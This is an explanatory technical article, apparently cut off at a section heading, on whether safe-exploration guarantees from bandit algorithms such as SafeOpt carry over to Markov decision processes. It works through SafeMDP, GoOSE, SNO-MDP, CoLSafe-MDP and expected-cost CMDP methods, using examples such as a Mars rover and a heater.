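# Do safe exploration guarantees proved for bandits carry over to sequential decision making?

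## Safe exploration in bandits and in sequential problems

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the learner tries an action, observes the result and adjusts what it does next. To find out which actions work well, it has to try some whose results it cannot yet predict, which researchers call exploration. Safe exploration means doing this without serious harm. This is difficult because the learner has to avoid dangerous actions before it has the data to identify them.

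Some of the cleanest safety guarantees come from bandit problems, in which the learner picks one option per round and its choice does not affect later rounds. Some algorithms for these problems stay within a safety boundary with high probability, even though they must learn where it is as they go. In sequential problems such as driving a car or running a power grid, each action changes the situation in which the learner must choose next, some changes are permanent, and harm may occur long after the action that caused it. How much of a bandit guarantee carries over to these problems depends on which of its assumptions still hold.

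Researchers were publishing on safe exploration by 2008. It became a named problem in AI safety when Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) included it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as one of five research problems about accidents. Their example is an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They point out that common exploration methods choose actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically, and so make no attempt to avoid danger. Two of the remedies they list recur throughout the later theory: letting the learner explore freely inside a region where even the worst action does limited or recoverable harm, and permitting only actions from which a trusted policy could still recover.

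### A heater and a rover

Tuning a heater is close to a pure bandit problem. In *Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning*, Fiducioso, Curi and colleagues (2019) adjusted two settings that govern how a controller opens a radiator valve when the room is too cold. The learner fixed both settings at the start of each day and received a score at the end, with lower scores being better. The score combined warm-up time, overshoot, valve movement and energy use, and the learner had to keep the first three within limits. In a simulated 25 m² room, with weather measured in Zug, Switzerland, from October 2016 to March 2017, the method cut the median score by 32% compared with the manufacturer's fixed settings. The same approach without safety limits cut it by 28%, after trying bad settings in its early days.

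This is a bandit problem because the learner can choose any pair of settings each morning, whatever it chose the day before. If Tuesday's settings make it chilly indoors, the chill does not carry over to Wednesday. The outside temperature changes the effect of a setting, and the learner takes it into account but cannot influence it. An outside variable like this is called a context.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) introduces its problem with the example of a rover on Mars. The learner controlling the rover does not know which ground is safe, and where the rover can go next depends on where it is. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (here, positions), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and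 a reward for each step. The learner chooses actions using a policy, which assigns to every state an action or a probability for each action. An episode is one run from a start state, and a reset returns the learner to the start afterwards. A programmer can reset a simulated rover at any time, which is not possible with a rover on Mars.

A constrained MDP (CMDP) has a cost as well as a reward, for instance a cost for every moment of wheel slip. The expected total cost of an episode, meaning the average over all possible random outcomes, must stay within a set budget.

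### How SafeOpt works

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm from which much of the later work starts. The learner faces a finite set of options. Each option x has an unknown mean reward f(x), and an option is safe if f(x) is at least a given threshold h. In round t the learner picks an option xₜ and observes f(xₜ) plus random noise. The guarantee has two parts, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

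- In every round t ≥ 1, f(xₜ) ≥ h.
- After a finite number of rounds, the option that the algorithm recommends is within ε of the best option that it could have reached safely from its starting point.

The safety guarantee applies to the mean, not to each noisy observation. For example, a safe heater setting can still produce a cold evening if someone leaves a window open.

The algorithm begins with a safe seed, one or more options that the user already knows to be safe. To learn about the others it uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the unknown values of f as jointly Gaussian. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), states how strongly the values at two options vary together. Given the observations y so far and noise variance λ, the model yields a mean and a variance for every option, tried or untried:

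μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x)

Here K holds the kernel values between the options already sampled, k(x) holds the kernel values between x and each sampled option, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose every option starts with a standard deviation of 1, λ is 0.1, and one option is sampled once. An option whose kernel value with the sampled one is 0.9 drops to a standard deviation of about 0.51, while one with a kernel value of 0.1 stays above 0.99. Testing one heater setting therefore reduces uncertainty about nearby settings but barely changes it for distant ones.

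SafeOpt uses the mean and standard deviation to build a confidence interval for each option, μₜ₋₁(x) ± √βₜ · σₜ₋₁(x), where βₜ sets the width. It intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so the intervals never widen. The lower end, lₜ(x), is the pessimistic estimate of the option's value, and the upper end, uₜ(x), is the optimistic one.

The next step extends safety to untried options. SafeOpt assumes that f is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its value changes by at most L per unit of distance between options. An option x′ joins the certified set if some already certified option x satisfies

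lₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance. Suppose that a heater setting must score at least 50 for comfort, that the data put the current setting at 56 or better, and that the score changes by at most 2 points per notch of the dial. Then every setting within three notches is safe, since 56 − 2 × 3 = 50.

SafeOpt uses pessimistic estimates to certify options as safe, then considers two kinds of certified option worth sampling. Potential maximisers are those whose optimistic estimate is at least as high as the best pessimistic one, so they might be the best. Expanders are those whose optimistic estimate is high enough that sampling them might enlarge the certified set. For example, if the optimistic estimate for the current heater setting is 62, a good enough result could certify settings up to six notches away, so the current setting is an expander. SafeOpt samples whichever maximiser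 or expander has the widest interval.

The certified set can grow only outward from the seed. If a stretch of unsafe settings lies between the seed and a better safe region, SafeOpt never crosses it, so the second half of the guarantee compares the result only with settings it could reach safely. The number of rounds in the guarantee grows with the size of that reachable region and with 1/ε².

### Why every round is safe at once

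The whole safety proof rests on one confidence event: every interval, for every option and in every round, contains the true value. If that event holds, take any certified option x′ and the option x that certified it. Then

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ lₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The first inequality is the Lipschitz assumption, the second follows from the confidence event, and the third is the certification rule. The chain holds in any round, regardless of how the learner chose its earlier samples. The learner's total risk is therefore δ, however long the process lasts.

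A guarantee that applied to each round separately would be far weaker. With an independent 1% risk on each of the roughly 145 days of the Zug heating season, the chance of at least one violation would be about 77%.

The joint guarantee requires wide confidence intervals. Sui and colleagues set βₜ = 2B + 300γₜ log³(t/δ), where B bounds a measure of how irregular f is relative to the kernel, and γₜ is the most information that t observations could yield about f. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) used a version of SafeOpt to tune the flight controller of a quadrotor drone. They warn that the theoretical width may be too conservative to be practical, and instead fixed the interval at two standard deviations. They note that a constant width roughly bounds the failure probability per round, not over all rounds. Fiducioso and colleagues also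 held β constant. The full joint guarantee therefore applied to neither experiment, although the algorithm never tried an unsafe setting on the drone in the first tuning task.

Sui and colleagues' own tests are consistent with this. On random functions drawn from the model that SafeOpt assumes, the algorithm was very unlikely to sample below the safety threshold. On film ratings, and on recorded muscle responses to spinal stimulation in injured rats (351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations), it sampled below the threshold only very rarely, while a standard bandit algorithm without a safety rule quickly did so. Both applications used stored data, so they tested the algorithm's choices but not its use in treating a live patient.

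Four assumptions carry the guarantee:

- The learner has a safe seed.
- It knows how smooth f is, through the kernel, the bound B and the Lipschitz constant L.
- The noise averages zero and has a known scale.
- The learner may sample any certified option next, whatever it sampled before.

Smoothness is the hardest assumption for practitioners to specify. Berkenkamp and colleagues warn that a wrong Lipschitz constant can lead the algorithm to try unsafe options, so they drop the constant and certify an option as safe when its own confidence interval lies above the threshold. Safety still holds if the confidence intervals contain the true values, but it becomes difficult to prove that the algorithm fully explores the reachable region. It is also doubtful whether anyone can know the kernel and B in a real application.

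Bandit problems include the freedom to sample by definition, so it is easy to overlook. Sui and colleagues consider only settings where "decisions do not cause state transitions", and they credit this restriction for simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees than those in earlier work on MDPs.

### What a Markov decision process adds

Sequential problems first add a state that the agent's own actions can change. In a bandit problem, a heater setting is safe or unsafe for a given outside temperature, which the heater does not affect. A rover's earlier moves determine whether it is on flat ground, where full speed is harmless, or at the edge of a crater, where full speed is ruinous. The safe seed therefore needs more than one safe action. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, assume a seed set of safe states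 with safe paths between all of them. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, require a complete policy that already keeps the expected cost within budget, which might come from a simulator or from past data.

Sequential problems also limit movement, so an agent can no longer sample any certified option it chooses. SafeOpt can jump to any input it has certified, which is why Murali and colleagues call it "essentially a bandit algorithm". A rover may have excellent evidence that a distant plateau is safe but no safe route to it. In proofs for MDPs, a state therefore counts as usable only if it is reachable and returnable, meaning that paths of certified states lead to it and back.

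The ability to return matters because some moves are irreversible. A rover can roll down into a basin with a level floor and exits that are all too steep to climb. It has broken no limit, but its only safe move is to stay. In a bandit problem, the seed is still available in the next round even if the confidence event fails, whereas the same failure may leave a rover unable to continue. Liaw and Plaut (2025) argue in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all theory of sequential decisions assumes that recovery is possible. In bandits, this assumption takes the form of bounded rewards, which limit the damage from one bad round. In MDPs, it usually takes the form of resets or a requirement that every state be reachable from every other.

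Feedback about safety is weaker when costs are delayed. After each choice, SafeOpt receives a noisy reading of the quantity being limited. A rover that drives into a shaded valley on a low battery, however, gets normal readings for hours. The limit now applies to a sum of future costs, which depends on the policy the rover follows afterwards, so the assumption of a direct reading with noise of known scale no longer holds. Wendl and colleagues respond by adding the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the further cost their safe policy would incur. When the total reaches the budget, the safe policy takes over, serving as what is called a backup policy.

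Noise in a bandit problem affects the measurement of an option but not its safety, whereas random transitions in an MDP can move the rover into danger. If the rover's wheels slip on a sandy slope one time in a hundred, a learner with perfect knowledge of the slope still faces that risk. The confidence event covers only estimation errors, so it can no longer guarantee by itself that every step is safe. Turchetta et al. and Murali et al. avoid this difficulty by assuming that each action has one certain result, known in advance.

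Without that assumption, the learner must learn where its actions lead as well as which states are safe. The assumption of known smoothness becomes more demanding because it must also cover the dynamics, and a small error in predicting one step can grow over later steps. Wendl and colleagues assume known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, the reward and the cost, a known bound on the irregularity of the dynamics, and Gaussian disturbances.

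Treating a whole episode as one round keeps the bandit guarantee in a sequential task. Berkenkamp and colleagues did this with their drone. An option was a pair of controller parameters, a round was a five-second manoeuvre, and a safety function could be the smallest distance to an obstacle during the flight. SafeOpt's proof then applies unchanged if each trial starts under the same conditions. But the learner can judge a policy only as a whole, and Wendl and colleagues object that such methods typically ignore the Markov structure and can handle only a few parameters. If the motion is random, the guarantee covers only the average safety reading for a parameter pair, not each flight.

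### Three meanings of "safe"

In a bandit problem an episode lasts one round, so a limit on the mean cost of every step is the same as a limit on the mean cost of every episode, but in an MDP the two differ. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven common formulations, most of which are variants of the three below. In the table, c is the cost of action aₜ in state sₜ, b is the limit, and T is the last step. Some authors also discount later costs.

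| What must be safe | Requirement | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ b at every step, with probability 1 | Any number of small costs |
| Every episode, in expectation | E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b | Single episodes far over budget, if others make up for them |
| Whole trajectory, with high probability | Pr(sₜ is in the safe set for all t ≤ T) ≥ 1 − δ | A fraction δ of runs that leave the safe set, however badly |

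Cost constraints are hardest to meet when they limit the cost of every step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) attributes this to the need to stay in the safe region at each moment regardless of randomness. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats an intermediate form, a limit on total cost that every run must respect, which is stricter than a limit on the average.

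A trajectory-level chance constraint requires the whole trajectory to stay safe with at least a set probability. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost. Suppose a rover makes runs of 100 steps and incurs a cost of 1 for each step on unsafe ground. Under one policy, one run in a hundred is spent entirely on unsafe ground and the rest avoid it. Under another, every run has exactly one unsafe step. Both policies have an expected cost of 1, but the first keeps 99% of its runs entirely safe and the second keeps none.

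The probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting the expected number to 0.01 makes a run at least 99% likely to be safe. Wachi and colleagues describe how researchers use this inequality to replace a chance constraint, which limits the probability directly but is hard to handle, with a stricter limit on the expected number of unsafe steps.

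The phrase "with high probability" can refer to chance in the data or to chance in a single run. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode during learning satisfies the constraint. This δ, like SafeOpt's, is the chance that the data give the learner wrong confidence bounds. The constraint limits expected cost, so an individual run can exceed the budget even when the bounds are correct. The δ in the last row of the table is the chance of a bad run under a given policy, and it would remain even if the learner knew the environment perfectly.

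## Proofs that carry certified sets into Markov decision processes

A limit on every step is the requirement in the table closest to what SafeOpt guarantees, and the bandit proof carries over to it almost intact. Turchetta and colleagues showed this in 2016 with SafeMDP, an algorithm that keeps SafeOpt's confidence intervals and certification rule and adds two conditions on movement.

In this problem, each state s has an unknown safety value g(s), which must be at least h in every state the learner visits. The learner can take a noisy measurement of g in its current state. There are finitely many states, and the learner knows in advance which state, next(s, a), follows from taking action a in state s. There is no reward. The learner aims to find as many safe states as possible without ever visiting an unsafe one.

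### The safe, reach and return operators

SafeMDP maintains two sets in each round t. The certified set Sₜ contains the states that the data show to be safe, and the usable set Ŝₜ contains those that the learner may actually visit. The usable set starts as the safe seed S₀. A state s enters the certified set by SafeOpt's rule, with the difference that the state s′ which certifies it must have been usable in the round before:

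Sₜ = {s : lₜ(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in Ŝₜ₋₁}

The learner may have no way of getting to a certified state. The reach operator therefore takes a set X and adds every state that is one move away from it:

reach(X) = X ∪ {next(s, a) : s in X, a any action}

The return operator also starts from X, and adds those states of a second set Y from which one move leads into X:

ret(Y, X) = X ∪ {s in Y : next(s, a) is in X for some action a}

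Applying ret again adds the states of Y that are two moves from X, then three, and so on. Since there are finitely many states, the set eventually stops growing. The final set, ret\*(Y, X), contains every state that has a route back to X running only through Y. A state is usable if it passes all three tests:

Ŝₜ = Sₜ ∩ reach(Ŝₜ₋₁) ∩ ret\*(Sₜ, Ŝₜ₋₁)

The test for moving outward needs to cover only one move per round, because the usable set can grow again in the next round. The test for returning must cover the whole path back before the learner sets off.

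In a bandit problem, both movement tests are always met. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) represents bandit problems and deterministic MDPs as graphs, with an edge from one decision to another if the learner may take the second right after the first. A bandit problem is a fully connected graph, so Ŝₜ equals Sₜ and only SafeOpt's rule applies. A deterministic MDP is a directed graph with many edges missing.

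The learner chooses where to measure from SafeOpt's expanders, which here are the usable states s with uₜ(s) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ outside Sₜ. It picks the expander with the widest confidence interval and travels there along the shortest safe path, found with Dijkstra's algorithm. It measures on arrival, updates the Gaussian process and begins the next round. It stops when no expander has an interval wider than a chosen accuracy ε.

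Safety can also depend on the action, as on a slope that a rover can safely descend but not climb. Turchetta and colleagues handle this without changing the algorithm. For each action a in state s, they insert an extra state between s and next(s, a) and give it the action's safety value.

### An example with four states

Suppose states A, B, C and D lie at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. The threshold is 0, the Lipschitz constant is 1, the seed is A, and the value of A is at least 2.5 according to the data. The possible moves are A to B, B to A, B to C, C to D and D to A.

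From the bound at A, the value of B is at least 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 and that of C at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so both enter the certified set. For D the bound is only 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so D stays out. In a bandit problem the learner could sample C at once. In the MDP it may not, although it has exactly the same evidence that C is safe. The only move out of C leads to D, and D may be unsafe. (C is also two moves from A, but that alone would delay it by just one round.)

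The learner therefore goes to B to measure there. Suppose that this gives B a lower bound of 2.2. D is two units from B, so its value is at least 0.2 and it enters the certified set. The learner already knew that C was safe, and it can now use C because it can return through D to A.

| Round | Lower bounds from measurements | Certified set | Usable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 2.5 | A, B, C | A, B |
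| 2 | A: 2.5, B: 2.2 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C |
| 3 | A: 2.5, B: 2.2 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |

The reach operator extends by one move per round, so D becomes usable one round after C. A learner that goes to C in round 2 can still leave through D, which is already in the certified set. Without the return test, the learner could have gone to C with no safe exit. In a simulation on Mars terrain, a version of the algorithm without that test soon got stuck.

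### Why every step is safe

If the confidence event holds, then in each round t, every state in Sₜ is safe and the learner can travel between any two states in Ŝₜ without leaving Sₜ. The proof is by induction, showing that both facts hold at the start and that they hold in any later round if they held in the round before.

They hold at the start by assumption. The states in the seed are safe, and paths inside the seed connect every pair of them. A seed with a single state, such as A in the example, meets the second condition trivially.

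Now suppose both facts hold in round t − 1. If a state s is in Sₜ, some state in Ŝₜ₋₁ certified it, so SafeOpt's chain of inequalities shows that s is safe.

For the second fact, take any two usable states p and q. Because p passed the return test, a path through Sₜ leads from p to some state in Ŝₜ₋₁. Because q passed the reach test, either q was already in Ŝₜ₋₁ or some state there is one move before it. By the induction assumption, there is a path between these two older states inside Sₜ₋₁. That path also lies inside Sₜ, because confidence intervals never widen, so the certified set never shrinks. Joining these paths gives a path from p to q through certified states only.

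The total risk is still δ, as in the bandit problem, however many states the learner crosses on its way to a measurement. Movement adds no risk only because the proof assumes that each action has one known result. If each move went as planned only 99% of the time, the learner would complete a certified return route of 50 moves without a slip only about 61% of the time, and the route would no longer guarantee that it could get back.

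### How much the learner explores

A learner that never left its seed would be perfectly safe, so the theorem has a second half about exploration. Imagine a learner that knows g to within ε in every state it can use. It applies the three tests with that knowledge, adds the states that pass, and repeats until there is nothing to add. Turchetta and colleagues call the final region R̄ε(S₀) and treat it as the most that any algorithm could hope to certify at that accuracy. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every visited state is safe and there is a round t ≤ t\* in which

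R̄ε(S₀) ⊆ Ŝₜ ⊆ R̄₀(S₀).

The usable set then contains everything that the imagined learner could find with accuracy ε, and nothing that it could not find with perfect accuracy. The limit t\* is the smallest whole number for which

t\* / (βₜ\* γₜ\*) ≥ C · |R̄₀(S₀)| / ε²,

where |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of states in the larger region, C depends only on the noise, and β and γ are the interval width and information terms from SafeOpt. Since both terms grow with t, halving ε at least quadruples t\*.

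This theorem keeps all of SafeOpt's assumptions about smoothness and noise. The learner can no longer choose freely among certified options to sample, and the theorem instead requires a finite set of states, known deterministic transitions, and a seed set whose states are mutually reachable. The learner must also be able to measure safety directly in its current state, so the theorem does not cover harm that appears only later.

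The formula for t\* also leaves out travel, because t counts measurements and not moves. The most uncertain expander may be at the far end of the map, and the next one back where the learner started. A later analysis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020), counts time steps instead, and its bound has an extra factor for the diameter of the MDP, which is roughly the longest trip the learner may have to make between two states.

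### Adding rewards and goals

A Mars rover usually has goals beyond finding out where it can drive, so Wachi and Sui give each state an unknown reward as well as an unknown safety value. They call the problem a constrained MDP, but they use SafeMDP's constraint, which requires every visited state to meet a safety threshold, rather than a limit on expected total cost.

Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, works in two phases. It first expands the usable set much as SafeMDP does, recording rewards along the way. It then keeps the usable set fixed and looks for the best policy inside it, so uncertainty about safety no longer complicates the planning. When planning, it treats each state's reward as equal to its optimistic estimate, so the learner favors states that might be good. If one turns out to be poor, its estimate falls and the plan changes.

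Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, the learner's policy is close to optimal at all but t\* time steps. Part of the remaining gap comes from uncertainty about rewards, and the rest equals δ times the largest possible total reward. This second part can be substantial. Their experiments use a discount factor of 0.99, so each step's delay reduces a reward's worth by 1%, and the largest possible total is 100 times the largest one-step reward. Setting δ to 0.05 then adds five times the largest one-step reward to the gap.

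The first phase can waste a lot of time checking the safety of states that the learner has no reason to visit. Wachi and Sui add a test for stopping it early. The test assigns a pessimistic reward to every state in the usable set and an optimistic reward to every other state that might still prove safe. If the best plan under these rewards stays inside the usable set, further exploration cannot be worthwhile and the second phase begins. The guarantee of a near-optimal policy still holds. A more practical version also accounts for how likely each outside state is to be safe. It stops sooner and keeps the safety guarantee, but loses the guarantee on reward.

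GoOSE, the algorithm in Turchetta and colleagues' 2019 paper, avoids the waste differently, by exploring only when a proposed decision needs to be certified. It is an add-on to an ordinary learning algorithm that does not account for safety. The ordinary algorithm proposes a decision, such as a place to drive to, from the optimistic set, which contains all those that could still prove safe. If the proposal is already in the usable set, the learner carries it out. If not, GoOSE looks for usable states where a measurement could help certify the proposal or a step on the way to it, and samples the most uncertain of these. It continues until the proposal becomes usable or drops out of the optimistic set. If the proposal drops out, the ordinary algorithm must propose something else.

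GoOSE also expands its usable set faster from the same data. SafeMDP applies its tests once per round, whereas GoOSE repeats them until the set stops growing. In a chain of m states where the bound at each state is good enough to certify the next, SafeMDP needs m − 1 rounds to reach the end and GoOSE needs one. In the four-state example, GoOSE would admit C and D in the same round.

GoOSE has the same safety proof as SafeMDP, and its worst-case number of measurements is of the same order, whatever rule it uses to rank its targets. In typical cases, though, it needs fewer measurements. On 800 randomly generated grid worlds with sides of 20 to 90 squares, GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer than SafeMDP to find a first safe path to a goal. These results do not test the joint safety guarantee, because the experiments with SafeMDP, GoOSE and SNO-MDP all used a constant interval width instead of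 the one in the theorems.

### Unknown moves, changing terrain and cheaper estimates

All of the proofs so far assume that the learner knows where its actions lead. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption but still assumes that each action in a given state has only one possible result. It also uses no safety function, and instead defines a state as safe if the learner can be sure of getting back from it to the seed.

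Smoothness now applies to the moves. If the learner takes the same action in two states that are a distance x apart, the resulting states are at most Lₛ · x apart, and a second constant limits the effect of changing the action. Suppose Lₛ is 1.5 and a step to the left from position 2 once led to position 1. The same action from position 3 must then lead to a position between −0.5 and 2.5. If the learner already knows it can get back from every state in that range, position 3 is safe too. Each new observation gives another such range for every untried action, and the true result must lie where all the ranges overlap.

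The induction is even shorter than SafeMDP's. A state joins the safe set only if some action leads from it into the existing safe set under every possible outcome, and a way back from that set is already known. No δ appears because the observations are noiseless and the Lipschitz constants are given. Overestimating the constants slows exploration but does not make it unsafe.

Bıyık and colleagues note that their method would lose its deterministic guarantee if it were extended to random moves. They also note that it must explore the edge of the safe set point by point, and that the number of points on that edge grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Both of their simulated environments had only one dimension. The definition of safety is also narrow, since it would count a damaging collision as safe if the robot could still drive home afterwards.

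SafeMDP's proof also fails if the terrain changes, because it relies on the certified set never shrinking. For example, a solar-powered lunar rover may find its route home in shadow an hour later. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) lets the safety value depend on time as well as place and assumes that it changes by at most a known amount per step. If a state's lower bound is 0.5 above the threshold and its safety value can fall by 0.1 per step, the state remains certified for five steps without a new measurement.

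The return test then has to change, because states that were safe in the last round may not be safe when the learner needs them. The learner must instead be able to move to a state that will be usable in the next round. But which states are usable in that round depends on which are usable in the one after it, and so on without end. Wachi and colleagues therefore replace the next usable set with a more cautious one, the states that would still be safe one step ahead in the worst case allowed by present data. Their theorem bounds the probability of entering an unsafe state, but it does not guarantee that the learner will always have another safe move. They claim only that their method reduces the chance of getting stuck. In 100 randomly generated environments, their learner never failed, while one that treated safety as constant failed 36 times.

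The newest algorithm in this line, CoLSafe-MDP by Murali and colleagues, replaces the Gaussian process itself. The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of observations, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. CoLSafe-MDP uses the Nadaraya–Watson estimator instead, which is a weighted average of nearby measurements:

ĝ(s) = Σ K(s, sᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(s, sᵢ)

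Here yᵢ is the measurement at state sᵢ, and the weight K is zero for any state further from s than a chosen bandwidth λ. The algorithm stores the two sums for every state. A new measurement changes only the sums of states within λ of the measured state, so the update takes the same time no matter how much data has already been collected.

The safe, reach and return tests and the induction stay the same, and only the confidence interval is new. Its half-width is a noise term plus L · λ, which accounts for averaging over neighbours with different values. The interval requires a known Lipschitz constant L but not the bound B on the function's irregularity, which practitioners find harder to estimate. With the settings that Murali and colleagues used on a grid of 400 states (L = 0.08, λ = 1, noise of 0.04 and δ = 0.05), the half-width is about 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten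 and 0.10 after a hundred, and it never falls below L · λ = 0.08. A smaller bandwidth λ would lower that floor but leave fewer measurements to average.

The floor also weakens the reward guarantee. The policy comes within 2β̄/(1 − γ) of the best one, where γ is now the discount factor and β̄ is a target half-width that must exceed L · λ. With the same settings and a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is always more than 16. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 100, so the guarantee is fairly loose. The proof also compares only policies that stay inside the certified set, and the paper has no counterpart to SafeMDP's theorem about how much that set must eventually cover. In the grid simulations, CoLSafe-MDP did better than these bounds suggest. It matched SNO-MDP's best reward with no violations and in far less computing time, although it needed more iterations to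 expand its safe set.

### Safe states that the learner never visits

The four-state example can also show that a learner following these proofs may never use some safe states. Suppose the true values are 2.7 at A, 1.9 at B, 1.5 at C and 1 at D. All four states are safe, and a loop connects them. To certify D from A or B, the learner needs a lower bound of 3 at A or 2 at B, but the true values are too low for any amount of measuring to produce either. A measurement at C would certify D, but the learner may not go to C until it has certified D, so both states remain off limits.

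A bandit learner would sample C at once, establish that its value is above 1, and so certify D. Both learners explore completely in the sense of their own theorems, because R̄₀(S₀) contains all four states in the bandit problem but only A and B in the MDP. The return test keeps the MDP learner out of C and D, although all four states are safe.

Better sensors can sometimes break this kind of deadlock. In *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, Wachi, Wei and Sui keep the reach and return tests but let the learner observe features of distant states, as a rover with a camera might. They assume that a state's safety is a fixed increasing function of a weighted sum of its features, and the learner estimates the weights from the places it has visited. A learner at B could then certify D by observing its features from there. The method also doesn't require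 safety to vary smoothly from place to place. As they point out, that assumption fails on a road where a pedestrian makes one spot far more dangerous than the next. The guarantee now depends on the right features, the right form of function, and enough initial data to fit the weights.

No sensor helps if the ground in between really is unsafe. A plateau behind a ridge that the rover cannot cross stays unexplored, even if the rover can see that it is level. A wide, safe valley at the bottom of a slope that the rover can descend but not climb also stays unexplored. The rover could drive there indefinitely without harm, but the return test excludes the valley because no route leads back to the seed. Whether entering the valley is dangerous depends on what the rover does afterwards, which is one reason for the objection that safety is a property of policies, not states.

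The guarantees on reward don't cover such places. Wachi and Sui define the optimal policy as the best one within R̄ε(S₀), the region the learner can safely explore from its seed. If the rocks in that region are worth 10 and those on the plateau are worth 1,000, a rover that collects the 10 is still optimal by this definition. The same algorithm could also explore the plateau if it had a second seed there, but someone would first have to know that the spot was safe and find a way to put the rover there.

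## Proofs for episodic problems with an expected-cost limit

SafeMDP's return test keeps a learner out of any place it could not leave on its own. A reset makes this test unnecessary. It also allows the reduction that Berkenkamp and colleagues used for their drone, in which each policy is one option and each episode is one round. For a CMDP, the bandit theorem then guarantees that every policy the learner runs has an expected cost within the budget. (Without resets, one bad episode could spoil all later ones, and the reduction fails.)

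The drone's learner had only two parameters to tune, but larger problems have far too many possible policies. A deterministic policy assigns an action to every combination of state and time step, so S states, A actions and H steps give A^(SH) policies. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, that is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

CMDP algorithms keep the reduction but share data between policies. If two policies send a rover across the same slope in the same way, one crossing provides evidence about both. The learner therefore estimates costs and transition probabilities for each combination of state, action and step, and uses these estimates to calculate the expected cost of any policy. The example has only 200 such combinations. The confidence event covers all 200 sets of estimates, and when it holds, the cost bounds of all 2¹⁰⁰ policies hold too.

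A bandit problem is an MDP with one state and one step. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proves its result for bandits first and then extends it to CMDPs, which makes it easy to see what changes between the two settings.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

In their bandit problem, an action a is a vector of d numbers, and its mean reward and mean cost are unknown linear functions of that vector. A policy π is a probability distribution over actions, with expected reward r(π) and expected cost c(π). It is safe if c(π) is at most the budget b. They write this constraint as a utility that must stay above a threshold, which is a cost limit with the sign reversed.

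Regret measures the learner's performance as the total expected reward it loses over K rounds compared with running the best safe policy in every round. If regret grows in proportion to √K, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

From the data so far, the learner computes least-squares estimates r̂(π) and ĉ(π). The uncertainty of a policy is

β(π) = E[√(aᵀΛ⁻¹a)], with Λ = I + Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ,

where the expectation is over the actions that π may take and the sum runs over the actions already taken. If the confidence event holds, ĉ(π) differs from the true cost by at most Cβ(π), where C is a known constant. The learner then solves an optimistic-pessimistic problem:

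maximise r̂(π) + C′β(π), subject to ĉ(π) + Cβ(π) ≤ b.

The objective favours policies that look good or that the learner knows little about. The constraint uses the pessimistic estimate of cost, so any policy that satisfies it is safe whenever the confidence event holds. As with SafeOpt, a single δ covers all rounds.

In early rounds the intervals may be so wide that no policy satisfies the constraint. The learner therefore needs a safe seed, here a policy π₀ whose expected cost is at most b − ξ, where the safety margin ξ is positive. Under Kitamura and colleagues' rule, the learner runs π₀ whenever Cβ(π₀) is greater than ξ/2 and otherwise solves the problem above.

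The threshold ξ/2 is the largest value of Cβ(π₀) that guarantees π₀ satisfies the pessimistic constraint. The estimate ĉ(π₀) can exceed the true cost, b − ξ, by up to Cβ(π₀), and the pessimistic estimate adds Cβ(π₀) again, so the pessimistic estimate is at most b − ξ + 2Cβ(π₀). Suppose the budget b is 10 and π₀ costs 8, so ξ is 2. Once Cβ(π₀) falls to 1, the pessimistic estimate is at most 8 + 1 + 1 = 10, so π₀ satisfies the constraint and the problem has a solution. If ξ were zero, Cβ(π₀) would have to reach zero, and the learner would run π₀ forever.

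Running π₀ produces data on the very actions whose uncertainty is holding the learner back. A standard result for linear bandits, the elliptical potential lemma, limits the sum of squared uncertainties over K rounds to roughly d log K. Each round in which the learner is unsure of π₀ uses up about (ξ/2C)² of that total, so the number of such rounds is at most of order

(dC²/ξ²) · log(K/δ).

The share of rounds spent on π₀ therefore falls towards zero, though halving the margin quadruples their number.

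### Why pessimism does not exclude the best policy for long

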